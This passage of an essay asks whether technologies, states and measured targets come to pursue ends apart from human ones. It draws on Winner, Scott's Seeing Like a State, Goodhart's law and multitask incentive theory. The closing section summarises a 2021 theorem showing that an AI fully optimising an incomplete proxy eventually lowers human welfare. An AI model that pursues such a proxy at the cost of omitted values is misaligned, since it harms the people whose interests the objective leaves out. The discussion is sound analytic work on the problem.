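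Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Joerges traces Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, measured a bridge with a yardstick decades later and guessed why it was so low. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive.

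He also doubts that the bridges made much difference. American parkways barred buses and trucks anyway, apparently except the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Raising two hundred bridges would have cost a great deal, and people without cars could reach the beaches by other routes. History News Network's *Fact Check* quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson as saying that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design attributed their height to cost.

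The dispute isn't over. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared twenty of Moses's bridges on the Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower. He now believes Shapiro. In an exchange reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, another historian, Peter Shulman, answers that even the highest parkway in the comparison had a clearance of only about ten feet three inches, too low for a modern bus to pass safely. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner says, ordinary parkway bridges would have stopped them too.

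The measurements suggest that Moses did something unusual, but they don't show why, and the evidence for a racist purpose behind the bridges is mostly Shapiro's word. Moses also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. That veto probably did more than the bridges to keep people without cars away, and it didn't require building anything.

### What remains without the bridges

Winner has a better example of a hidden purpose. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting the moulders' union at his reaper factory in Chicago, spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled men could run. The machines made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, and at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

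The machines served McCormick's end. They had a goal only because he assigned it, which is the weakest way of having one, and they did nothing to pursue it once he lost interest.

Winner also says that a technology can favour some people over others without anyone planning it. Engineers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could afford one. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. The case supports the divergence thesis, at least for the pickers and small farmers, but not the goal thesis.

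Joerges rejects the story about Moses, but in a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), he says that Moses's intentions play no significant role in his argument and that he doubts Winner's claims about any artefact. He thinks buildings have effects because people recognise rules about who may use them, and that a building's shape rarely matters except in trivial ways.

Winner points out that the buses, pavements and buildings of the 1970s shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. A flight of steps stops someone in a wheelchair even if the rules allow her to enter. Similarly, if New York had lifted its ban on buses, the low bridges would still have kept them out, so infrastructure can preserve the effect of a decision after people have reversed it.

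### Systems that require a social order

Winner thinks some technologies leave people less choice. Friedrich Engels argued in an 1872 essay against the anarchists that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if the workers owned it, because everyone has to keep time with the steam engine. Winner's own clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that even a democracy has to keep it under a rigid chain of command. He says other technologies are merely compatible with a certain political order. Supporters of solar power made this weaker claim when they said it suited local democracy.

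It is often hard to tell which kind a case is. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways required the first managerial hierarchies in American business, because small family firms couldn't run trains safely over long distances. Winner cites car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as counterexamples, but leaves the question open.

Even where Chandler is right, a requirement is different from a goal. A railway needs managers if people want the trains to run safely. If the managers all left, the trains would stop or crash, and nothing in the track or the engines would try to recruit new ones. Similarly, a captain's authority depends on somebody wanting to go to sea, because, as Winner himself notes, a ship in dock needs only a caretaker.

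His more worrying point is that depending on such a system changes how people argue. Someone who wants railway workers to have a say in running the line is told that this is no way to run a railroad. Plutonium fuel was under serious consideration when Winner wrote, and he expected it to change arguments about civil liberties in the same way. Citizens can weigh the fuel against the police powers needed to guard it before their country has any plutonium, but after a theft almost everyone would agree to police searches.

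In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner had earlier called this kind of change "reverse adaptation", meaning that people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Hanks and Hanks stress the role of advertising, which persuades the public to want what companies already make. Winner also described large systems as looking for a new mission to match their capabilities, though the looking is done by people, who usually work in the system.

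### Momentum and lock-in

In his history of electrification, *Networks of Power* (1983), Thomas Hughes argued that a large technical system acquires "momentum" as companies invest in its equipment, engineers build careers on it, and schools train people to run it. As a system matures, society has less influence over it, and it has more influence over society.

One of his cases, from a 1969 article, is the German chemical firm BASF. Before the First World War its chemists learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure, and during the war the government wanted vast amounts of it for explosives. After the war the firm had expensive plant and a staff skilled in high-pressure chemistry. They turned to making methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported petrol, especially after oil prices fell, and in December 1933 the firm's successor,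 IG Farben, secured a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

The firm's managers and chemists found a new use each time an old one failed. The pattern looks like an adaptive goal, but the equipment only made some options cheaper than others. "Momentum" is a good word for the equipment's part, because the equipment made the firm's course hard to change but doesn't explain why the firm took that course.

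Hanks and Hanks give a more familiar example. Once families live in scattered houses, far from shops, schools and work, driving makes sense and an underground railway does not. Each family may be choosing sensibly, and a politician who proposes the railway will still lose the argument.

Economists call a related problem lock-in, where people stay with an inferior technology because everyone else uses it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that this had happened with the keyboard. Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, when jammed keys were a problem. Typists learned it because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though US Navy tests suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within days.

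Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy tests badly designed and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in them. In a 1956 government study, typists needed more than twenty-five days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. A typist who types ten hours a week and becomes 4% faster on the new layout would save about 21 hours a year. She would need almost five years to recover a hundred hours of training, so she could reasonably decide not to switch.

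Their objection weakens David's main example more than his general idea, since a bad standard could still survive where nobody can switch alone. It does show that proving lock-in takes more than persistence, because one also has to show that people would be better off switching even after paying for the change. Even if David was right about keyboards, the layout did nothing to keep itself in use.

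### Whether roads create their own traffic

Unlike keyboards, roads may create the demand that justifies building more of them. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner tested part of this idea in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) by comparing the length of highway lanes with the distance people drove in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003.

A simple comparison could mislead, because planners may build roads where they expect traffic. Duranton and Turner therefore used three old maps, showing explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898, and the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. A route that suited a railway often suits a road, but the railway builders of 1898 were not responding to commuters in 2003. So where the old maps predict that a city will have more highway, its recent traffic is unlikely to be the reason. In simplified form, the relationship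 they estimated was

log(distance driven) = constant + *ρ* × log(lane length)

where *ρ* is the percentage by which driving rises when lane length rises by 1%. Their preferred estimate for interstate highways was 1.03. A city that expands its highways from 1,000 to 1,100 lane-kilometres can thus expect about 10.3% more driving on them, and each lane ends up about as full as before. The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from commercial vehicles and from people who moved to the city. Little of it came from other roads.

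This is strong evidence that new highways attract traffic, but a feedback loop also requires a government that responds to traffic by building more roads. Suppose the government adds 5% more road whenever driving grows by 10%. An initial expansion of 10% brings 10.3% more driving, which brings about 5.2% more road, and so on in shrinking steps until the network is roughly 21% larger. If the government instead expanded roads by the same percentage as driving, the growth would continue until land, money or would-be drivers ran out. Which outcome occurs depends on the government's budget rule, which a legislature can change.

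People who drive on a new highway are choosing trips they want. But if traffic ends up as slow as before, existing drivers save no time, and many new drivers gain little, because they could already have driven at that speed and chose not to. Some people do benefit, such as a family that can now live near the new road in a cheaper house. Duranton and Turner roughly calculated that, without a charge for driving at busy times, America already had more of these roads than were worth their cost. Drivers don't pay for the delay they cause one another, much as each fish farmer didn't pay for most of his pollution.

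When Stockholm tried a congestion charge in 2006, traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth. It rose again after the trial ended, and fell again when the city made the charge permanent in 2007. People responded to prices throughout, and nothing in the road network acted to restore the traffic.

### Haff's technosphere

The geologist Peter Haff argues in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) that large-scale technology forms a "technosphere", comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere, and that it has a "quasi-autonomous dynamics" even though people are essential to creating it. In an interview published by HKW, a Berlin arts centre, he defines the technosphere as the sum of humans and their technology, including art museums and the water bottles on the table.

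He gives six rules for how people and the technosphere interact. Large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in them, and most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. An electrician gets her orders from a supervisor, for example, and neither of them can redesign the grid. Nobody can control a system that can behave in more ways than they can, and people interact directly only with things on roughly their own scale. Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running. In return, it must provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and work.

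Szerszynski (2016), in *Viewing the technosphere in an interplanetary light*, adds that on Haff's account people are less and less able to opt out of the technosphere, or to change its tendency to draw in more of the Earth's resources. This fairly describes most people's relationship to the power supply. Haff's view resembles Ellul's, but Haff tries to derive it from physical principles instead of a shared devotion to efficiency.

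Critics object to what the description leaves out. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) complains that it treats labour as a kind of metabolism and hides the violence involved in producing waste. Describing "humans" as parts leaves out the difference between the owner of a mine and the people living downstream. Gaian Systems considers a humane technosphere conceivable and perhaps achievable, but doesn't expect to reach it by championing the technosphere as an autonomous force. Haff could answer that, under his rules, *most* people have little influence, but a few people, or many acting together, could still have a lot.

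The technosphere does badly on the tests for having a goal. Nobody designed it as a whole. Its persistence can't be a selected effect either, because selection needs several things that survive at different rates, and there is only one technosphere. Companies and machines within it compete, but this doesn't give the whole a goal, just as competition doesn't give a market one.

The case that the technosphere has goals of its own is stronger on feedback, but human goals can explain that evidence too. World energy use fell by about 4.5% in 2020, during the pandemic, and rose by almost 6% the next year, passing its earlier level. This recovery resembles a maintained outcome, but it happened as people who had stayed at home went back to work and travel. Anyone who knew that they wanted to do so could have predicted it without assuming that the technosphere had a goal of its own.

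The causal test, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different results, is the most awkward for Haff. The technosphere would pass, because the world would stop drilling for oil if oil stopped being useful. But Haff counts people as parts of the technosphere, and they are the parts that would notice and change course. Without them, the technosphere is mostly pipes, roads and automatic controls, which would keep doing the same thing until they ran out of fuel or broke.

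Haff's last two rules are also less gloomy than the rest of his account. A system that cannot run without people's work has to keep most of them alive and able to work, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about economies and states. But this protects only most people, and guarantees them only what they need to function.

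## Scott on how states simplify what they govern

An early modern king depended on his subjects for taxes and soldiers, but he knew little about how many there were, who held which field, or how much grain a province would produce. Weights and measures varied from one district to the next. Local notables liked this because a tax collector who didn't understand the local bushel had to take their word for the harvest. With so little information, the king risked demanding so much that his subjects fled or revolted, or too little to meet his needs.

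Scott (1936–2024), who taught political science and anthropology at Yale, starts from this ignorance in *Seeing Like a State*. He calls the remedy legibility, which means arranging people and nature so that a central authority can count, compare and manage them. In a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, he illustrates it with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names suit everyone who lives there. But several neighbouring towns also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver could not use that name to tell an ambulance where to find her. The state calls the road Route 77 on its maps and gives no other road that number.

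### How officials remake what they record

Scott argues that a state wants taxes, soldiers and order, and that its officials record only the facts that serve those ends. They then use the state's power to make the world resemble the record, because such a world is easier to run. Later, something they left out of the record turns out to have been needed.

Surnames show the first three steps. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent surname, and their neighbours didn't need one to tell them apart. When Florence tried to list its people and their wealth for taxation in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. States later made fixed surnames compulsory so that officials could identify a person from a name on a tax roll or conscription list.

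Officials sometimes create the thing they meant to describe. In Batavia, now Jakarta, the Dutch classified a varied group of people as Chinese, although these people did not describe themselves that way. The Dutch gave them their own quarter, courts, schools and headmen. Scott says that after about sixty years, people had embraced the category as their identity.

The French tax on doors and windows, introduced in the 1790s, shows how an omission can hurt people. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting its doors and windows. In an early example of people adapting to a measure, peasants built houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century.

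### The German forests

Scott's model for how states simplify what they govern is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed mainly between 1765 and 1800. They wanted to know how much wood, and therefore how much money, a prince could take from his forests every year. They sorted trees into five sizes and used the geometry of the cone to estimate the timber in a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size. A trunk 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base holds about 1.26 cubic metres by this method. Surveyors counted the trees of each size in a sample plot and scaled the result up to the whole forest. A prince with 8,000 hectares of forest, whose trees took 80 years to mature, could fell 100 hectares a year indefinitely as long as someone replanted them.

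The tables had no column for the leaves that villagers fed to animals, the twigs they burned, or the bark they used for medicine and tanning. Foresters then began to grow forests that fitted the tables. They planted Norway spruce or Scots pine of the same age in straight rows and cleared the underbrush. Crews could manage such forests with a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century, these forests gave steady yields at low cost.

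The first spruces grew in soil that an older, mixed forest had built up. Problems appeared after foresters replanted. Dead wood, insects, birds and mammals had kept the soil fertile, and foresters had removed the dead wood and, with it, many of the animals. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that production commonly fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. Even-aged trees also blew down together in storms, and a pest that attacked spruce could spread through the whole forest.

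Later research supports only part of this story. In *Sustainability of Forest Plantations* (1999), the British forester Julian Evans revisited a 1923 report of failing spruce in Saxony. The report had found a severe drop in quality in about 8% of replanted stands, and Evans blamed much of this on planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014) that spruce and beech stands were adding wood 10 to 30% faster than in 1960, mainly because of warmer and longer growing seasons. This makes a general collapse in yields hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the soil was unharmed, since the trees might have grown even faster on better soil.

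Villagers also caused some of the damage. For generations they raked up fallen leaves and needles to bed their animals, which took nutrients out of the forest. The word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, which Scott connects with the planted forests, became common in the 1980s because of fears about air pollution.

Scott's point about vulnerability has held up better. Between 2018 and early 2021, drought, storms and bark beetles destroyed about half a million hectares of tree cover in Germany, much of it spruce.

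### The Tanzanian villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted scattered farmers to live together in villages. He argued that unless they did, the country could not give them schools, hospitals, clean water or electricity, and they could not use tractors. At first the government relied mostly on persuasion, and by 1973 about 2 million people lived in the new villages. That November Nyerere ordered everyone to be living in a village within three years.

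By 1977 he could report about 13 million people in 7,684 villages. Some had stayed where they were while officials declared their settlement a village, but Scott estimates that at least 5 million moved. Soldiers and militiamen loaded families onto trucks, and in many places they burned or pulled down the old houses so that nobody would go back.

Officials liked to place villages along roads, where they were easy to reach. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Farmers who had spread their plots over different soils now had to walk a long way to their fields, and could no longer guard the crops against animals. Crowding helped spread cholera among people and disease among livestock. Bringing all the herders' cattle to one place ruined the pasture.

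The harvest figures are hard to interpret. State agencies bought about 106,000 tonnes of maize in 1972–73 and only about 24,000 in 1974–75, and the country had to import large amounts of food. But many areas were short of rain in those years, and farmers could also avoid the state's low prices by selling privately or eating what they grew. Purchases recovered to more than 200,000 tonnes by 1977–78, after the government had raised its prices. The economist Andrew Coulson argued that rainfall records for the decade do not support blaming drought for the shortages. The moves probably made a bad harvest considerably worse, though it is hard to say by how much.

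In *High on Modernity?* (2007), Leander Schneider doubts that the Tanzanian campaign fits Scott's picture of planners with too much faith in science. Officials moved people in a hurry and often ignored technical advice. He attributes the trouble more to leaders' belief that they knew what was good for peasants and had the right to impose it. A soil survey before each move would have satisfied a scientific planner and prevented some of the worst choices of site.

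### What turns a simplification into a disaster

Every map leaves things out, and most maps harm nobody. Scott thinks that the great disasters of state planning needed four conditions together:

1. The state has ordered nature and society administratively, with surveys, registers and standard units.
2. Its leaders hold what he calls a high-modernist belief, a strong confidence that experts can redesign a whole society on scientific lines.
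3. The state is able and willing to force the design on people.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or colonial rule.

The blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) interprets Scott as opposing authoritarian power but not science itself. Tanzania escaped a worse outcome because it did not fully meet his fourth condition, a civil society too weak to resist the state. The Tanzanian state was fairly weak, and peasants fled, smuggled, traded unofficially and delayed complying.

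Scott calls the knowledge that planners miss *metis*, a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus. It means practical skill that people learn from experience in a particular place and that is hard to write down as rules. In the Malaysian village where he did fieldwork, red ants were ruining a mango crop. An old man knew that black ants would fight them and where black ants liked to lay their eggs. He set out palm fronds for the eggs, moved the fronds to the tree, and waited for the eggs to hatch.

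Formal organisations depend on this kind of knowledge more than their rules suggest. Workers can slow a factory's production to a crawl without striking, by following every regulation exactly. Brasília, the capital Brazil built from a single plan in the late 1950s, relied on people its planners had ignored. Scott reports that by 1980 three-quarters of its population lived in settlements the planners had never anticipated. Many of the earliest settlements housed the workers who had built the city.

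### Different ends or missing knowledge

Scott's cases can support the complaint that the state pursued goals its people didn't share, or the different complaint that it pursued roughly their goals but didn't know how to achieve them. Only the first fits the idea of an institution with ends of its own, because a planner who fails through ignorance is still trying to serve ends he shares with everyone else.

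One way to separate the two is to ask what the planners would have done if someone had told them the missing fact in time. This is much like the causal test for agency.

| Case | What the planners left out | Who suffered | Would knowing have changed their plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French window tax | The health of people in dark houses | Peasants | Probably not, since the tax still raised money |
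| German forests: villagers' uses | Fodder, kindling, bedding and medicine | Villagers | Probably not, since these brought the prince little revenue |
| German forests: soil | What had kept the old forest fertile | The forests' owners | Yes: by the 1880s some foresters were calling for mixed forest |
| Soviet collectivisation | What peasants knew about farming their land | Peasants | No: Stalin received reports of famine and kept taking grain |
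| Tanzanian villages | Soils, walking distances and disease | Farmers, and a government that had to import food | In part: it wanted bigger harvests, but it also wanted control |

German forestry failed two groups of people for different reasons. Villagers lost their fodder and kindling as soon as the plantations replaced the old forest, while the scheme was working as the prince intended. His successors lost timber generations later because nobody had understood the soil. Better science could have saved the timber, but it would have done little for the villagers unless they also had some power over the prince.

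Soviet collectivisation is the clearest case of a state's ends diverging from those of its people. High estimates put the death toll at around 10 million. Scott notes that the collective farms were poor at growing food but let the state decide what peasants planted, set their real wages and take a large share of the grain. Stalin had reason to consider collectivisation a success by those aims.

Tanzania is harder to classify. Nyerere seems to have been sincere about schools and clinics, and primary school enrolment more than doubled between 1974 and 1980. But in 1969 the ruling party had dissolved the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of about seventeen self-governing villages whose members had chosen to live and farm together. These villages were much closer to what Nyerere said he wanted than any of the villages to which the army later trucked people, so lack of knowledge alone does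 not explain why the party dissolved the association instead of studying it.

Leaders can also cause their own ignorance. According to Scott, Lenin thought the party could learn nothing from workers except bad ideology, so he wanted information to travel only from the party to the workers. His fellow revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg warned that a socialism decreed by a dozen intellectuals would leave no way to correct mistakes. Even if Lenin meant well, one could still blame him for what he didn't know, because he had helped silence the people who could have told him.

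### Scott's debt to Hayek, and whether markets simplify too

Economists who read Scott on local knowledge immediately thought of Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a particular machine, field or customer. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and distant manufacturers use less tin without having to know why.

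In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist DeLong (1999) says that Scott's main arguments are Hayek's and that Scott barely acknowledges it. DeLong, who describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, suspects that Scott feared being taken for a free-marketeer. Scott says in his introduction that his conclusions apply as much to standardisation by markets as by bureaucrats, a claim DeLong calls "at best undemonstrated".

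His counterexample is the hard, tasteless supermarket tomato that growers bred for machine picking, which people choose to buy because it is cheap. He also sees *metis* throughout modern business, even in the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode to scan. Companies that try to design such skill out of their workers' jobs usually fail, and they lose customers to competitors who value it. Some *metis* is also no loss, and Scott himself admits that few people regret the art of scrubbing clothes on a stone once they have something better.

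Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, answers that Scott has good reasons to disagree with Hayek but underplays them. In a later passage that Cato Unbound reproduces, Farrell argues that long-distance trade relies on standard categories, which destroy local knowledge instead of passing it on. In the Chicago grain trade, for example, farmers once shipped wheat in their own sacks, and a buyer could inspect each lot. In the 1850s the city's traders adopted standard grades, and warehouses poured all the wheat of one grade into the same bin. A farmer with exceptionally clean wheat then got the same price as a neighbour whose wheat barely passed.

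Timothy B. Lee, another contributor to the exchange, replies that people always discard information when they cooperate on a large scale. He thinks markets have an advantage because they let standards compete. If shoppers tire of hard tomatoes, a firm can set a stricter standard and sell better ones. When governments impose a standard, or give companies the power to impose one, nobody can try an alternative. His example is the American copyright law of 1998, which let film studios dictate what a DVD player could do, including whether viewers could skip the advertisements.

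Scott accepted in his reply that standardisation can bring large gains in wealth and freedom, and that coercion is a matter of degree. Language, for instance, is standardised, yet its speakers can change it. But he thought capitalist firms constantly try to escape competition by lobbying and forming monopolies, and that a poor person who sells a kidney to buy food is free only in the narrowest sense. The political theorist Jacob T. Levy pressed him to say when markets simplify on their own and when they do so with the state's help. Levy wrote that a high price for land may push a farmer to sell, but not in the way the Union Army pushed American Indians.

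*Markets and Metis*, a 2024 article, traces the disagreement to Hayek's view that the price system is indispensable and Scott's view that capitalist markets simplify in perverse ways. These exchanges suggest that Farrell is right that markets lose knowledge, and that DeLong is right that Scott hasn't shown the results to be as bad as those of state simplification. Scott's own four conditions suggest why they might not be. A firm in a competitive market can simplify as drastically as any ministry, but it usually can't force people to take part.

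From 1928, managers at Henry Ford's rubber plantation in Brazil planted trees close together in the Amazon, where wild rubber trees grow far apart, and leaf blight spread through the plantation. The mistake was much like that of the German foresters, but Ford's company bore most of the financial loss. It gave up and sold the land to the Brazilian government in 1945.

### What people gain from being legible

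Scott never claimed that people would be better off if the state couldn't see them. In the book he discusses a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in 1941, under German occupation, with a dot for every ten Jews in each neighbourhood. The map helped the Nazis deport them, but he points out that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed them.

Vaccination depends on this kind of information. In the campaign that eliminated smallpox from India in 1975, health workers searched for cases house by house and vaccinated the people around each one. They needed lists of villages and households to know where to go. To find cases the lists didn't record, they showed residents a picture of a child with smallpox and asked whether they had seen anyone who looked like that.

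Legal title to land can help poor people as well as tax collectors. *Property Rights for the Poor* (2010), by Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky, compares families in a Buenos Aires squatter settlement who received titles with others there who did not. Families received titles only if the former owner of their plot had accepted the government's compensation, which had nothing to do with the families. Those with titles improved their houses more and kept their children in school longer, though they could borrow only slightly more. Lee's warning applies to titles too, since colonial governments often drew boundaries that moved land from peasants to people with friends in the administration.

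When Britain introduced a pension for people over seventy in 1909, applicants had to prove their age, but many old people in Ireland had no birth certificate because the registration of all births there had begun only in 1864. Some supported their claims by saying that they remembered the great storm of January 1839. The state had to rely on local memory because it had not kept records that would have helped these people.

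In the Cato Unbound exchange, the libertarian economist Donald J. Boudreaux asked his fellow libertarians why people were not freer before the modern state existed, if an ignorant state leaves people free. DeLong offers part of the answer. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away soldiers he had trained and paid, and DeLong describes the landlords using such men to intimidate their tenants. One tenant, a free man named Anoup, wrote to his landlord calling himself a "wretched slave" and begging for mercy over a debt. The emperor's weak control of the countryside had not freed Anoup from his landlord's power. Better state records might not have freed him either, because the landlord, Flavius Apion, had also served as head of Justinian's bureaucracy.

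## How measured targets displace the ends they stand for

Once a state has the numbers that make its subjects legible, officials can use those numbers to collect taxes and also to reward and punish the people who do the state's work. A school may lose its staff if too few pupils pass a test, and a hospital manager may lose her job if patients wait too long. Test scores and waiting times are proxies, and people under pressure to improve a proxy can often do so without serving the end it stands for. An institution can therefore diverge from human ends even when its leaders want what the public wants.

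### Goal displacement, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The American sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A bureaucracy needs officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes those who do. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them in cases the rule-makers never imagined. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the country for five years without a break, having been away in Antarctica on Byrd's American expedition.

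Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, formulated Goodhart's law in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. As quoted by Bevan and Hood (2006) in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, the law is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". They explain that people change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them.

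Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more officials base decisions on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a company running a programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, earned more if its pupils' test scores rose, and it taught them questions from the test.

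A single police station could go through all of this. Suppose a city promises its police chief a bonus if reported crime falls. Sergeants start talking victims out of filing reports, so reported crime falls but actual crime does not, as Goodhart would expect. Detectives now have fewer reports to work from and catch fewer burglars, the kind of damage Campbell warned about. Years later the city drops the bonus, but the station goes on discouraging reports because its officers learned the job that way. Only this last stage is goal displacement, and it is the hardest to reverse because there is no longer a reward to remove.

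### Ten hours and two tasks

A measure can do damage even when nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding one part of a job can harm another. One of its examples is the debate over paying teachers according to test scores.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between basic skills, which a test measures, and curiosity, which no test measures. Pupils need both, so let

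value = √(hours on basic skills × hours on curiosity)

| Hours on basic skills | Hours on curiosity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary she has no financial reason to favour either task, and will split her time evenly if the school asks. If the school pays her for test scores and she cares only about money, she will spend all ten hours on basic skills for even a tiny bonus, and the value falls to zero. This happens even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

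Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general result about a builder renovating a house. If the job is worthless without some work that nobody can measure, such as care over details, the owner should pay him a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus, because people enjoy working up to a point, and that an hour of measured work tires him as much as an hour of unmeasured work.

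The all-or-nothing result is too stark for most teachers, who care about their pupils as well as their pay. One can add this to the example. Let *b* be the bonus for an hour spent on basic skills, measured against how much the teacher cares about one unit of value to her pupils. If she maximises the sum of the two, her pupils get

value = 5 / √(1 + *b*²)

A bonus of 0.1 reduces the value only to 4.98, a bonus of 0.5 to 4.47, and a bonus of 2 to 2.24. The middle bonus may still be worth paying if it makes her work harder. If she worked twelve hours instead of ten, the value would be 5.37, higher than under the fixed salary. With the largest bonus she would have to work more than 22 hours just to get back to 5.

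The case for weak incentives depends on what else the worker does. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward one task less as the other tasks competing for the worker's time become harder to measure. A stronger reward makes sense if work on one task helps with the others, for example if pupils who read fluently learn to argue more easily. The employer can also split the job, paying one teacher a bonus for teaching basic skills and another a salary for teaching everything else.

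They think this helps explain why companies use bonuses less than simpler theories predict. In American fast-food chains, a franchisee paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of an identical company-owned restaurant typically got no incentive pay. The franchisee also owned the restaurant's future value, so he had a reason not to ruin its reputation to raise this month's sales. By the same reasoning, a ministry's flat salaries may protect work that nobody knows how to measure, so they are not necessarily a sign of bad management.

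### What happens if the optimisation never stops

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective and leaves it to work. The model relates to Paul Christiano's worry about AI that pursues easily measured goals, but it is based on the principal-agent problem from economics and applies equally well to a ministry that sets targets for a hospital.

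They describe the world by *L* things that people value, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L). Welfare, *U*(*s*), rises whenever any one of them rises. All of them draw on the same limited resources, which the model expresses as a constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each of them. The proxy counts only *J* of the *L* things, with *J* < *L*. The theorem is then:

In this model, a state *s* has *L* attributes, is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and has true utility *U*(*s*). The proxy is a continuous, strictly increasing function of only *J* < *L* of those attributes. If the feasible states with utility at least *u* form a compact set for every *u*, then fully optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to any chosen level *u* or less, provided that some omitted attribute *s*_k can fall low enough. Specifically, its lowest possible value must be below a threshold *B* that depends on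 *u*, the proxy and *k*.

"Compact" means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or undesirable. When a proxy omits something people value and everything competes for the same resources, continued optimisation eventually makes people worse off. If the omitted thing can fall far enough, there is no limit to how much worse off they can become.

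The proof starts with any acceptable level of welfare and the state with the highest proxy score among those that reach it. Moving a small amount of resources from something the proxy omits to something it counts raises the score. So the state with the highest score of all must fall below the chosen level of welfare, however low that level is.

One example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a welfare of 16, and the designers optimise only revenue and engagement. As the site shifts resources, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where welfare reaches its maximum of 20. It then reaches 7, 7, 1 and 1, where welfare is back to 16,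 and finishes near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where welfare is about 14. The loss stops there if none of the four can fall below zero. During the first part of this path, the designers would see real improvement and have good reason to think they had chosen the right target.

Real organisations break several of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | What often happens in organisations |
|---|---|
| The proxy stays the same | Ministers and managers revise targets, sometimes every year |
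| The optimiser pushes the proxy as far as it can go | People stop once they reach the target |
| The optimiser cares about nothing except the proxy | Many teachers and doctors also care about the people they serve |
| Everything people value competes for the same resources | Some measured work also helps the unmeasured work |
| More of what the proxy counts cannot make up indefinitely for losing what it omits | This usually holds |
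| What the proxy omits can fall very far | Laws, lawsuits and departing customers often set a limit |

Planners usually regard holding back output to avoid a harder target as a fault. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a factory director who far exceeded the plan could expect a harder one. Bevan and Hood quote the advice that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105%, but never by 125%. This restraint reduced Soviet output, but it also meant that no director pushed measured output to its limit.

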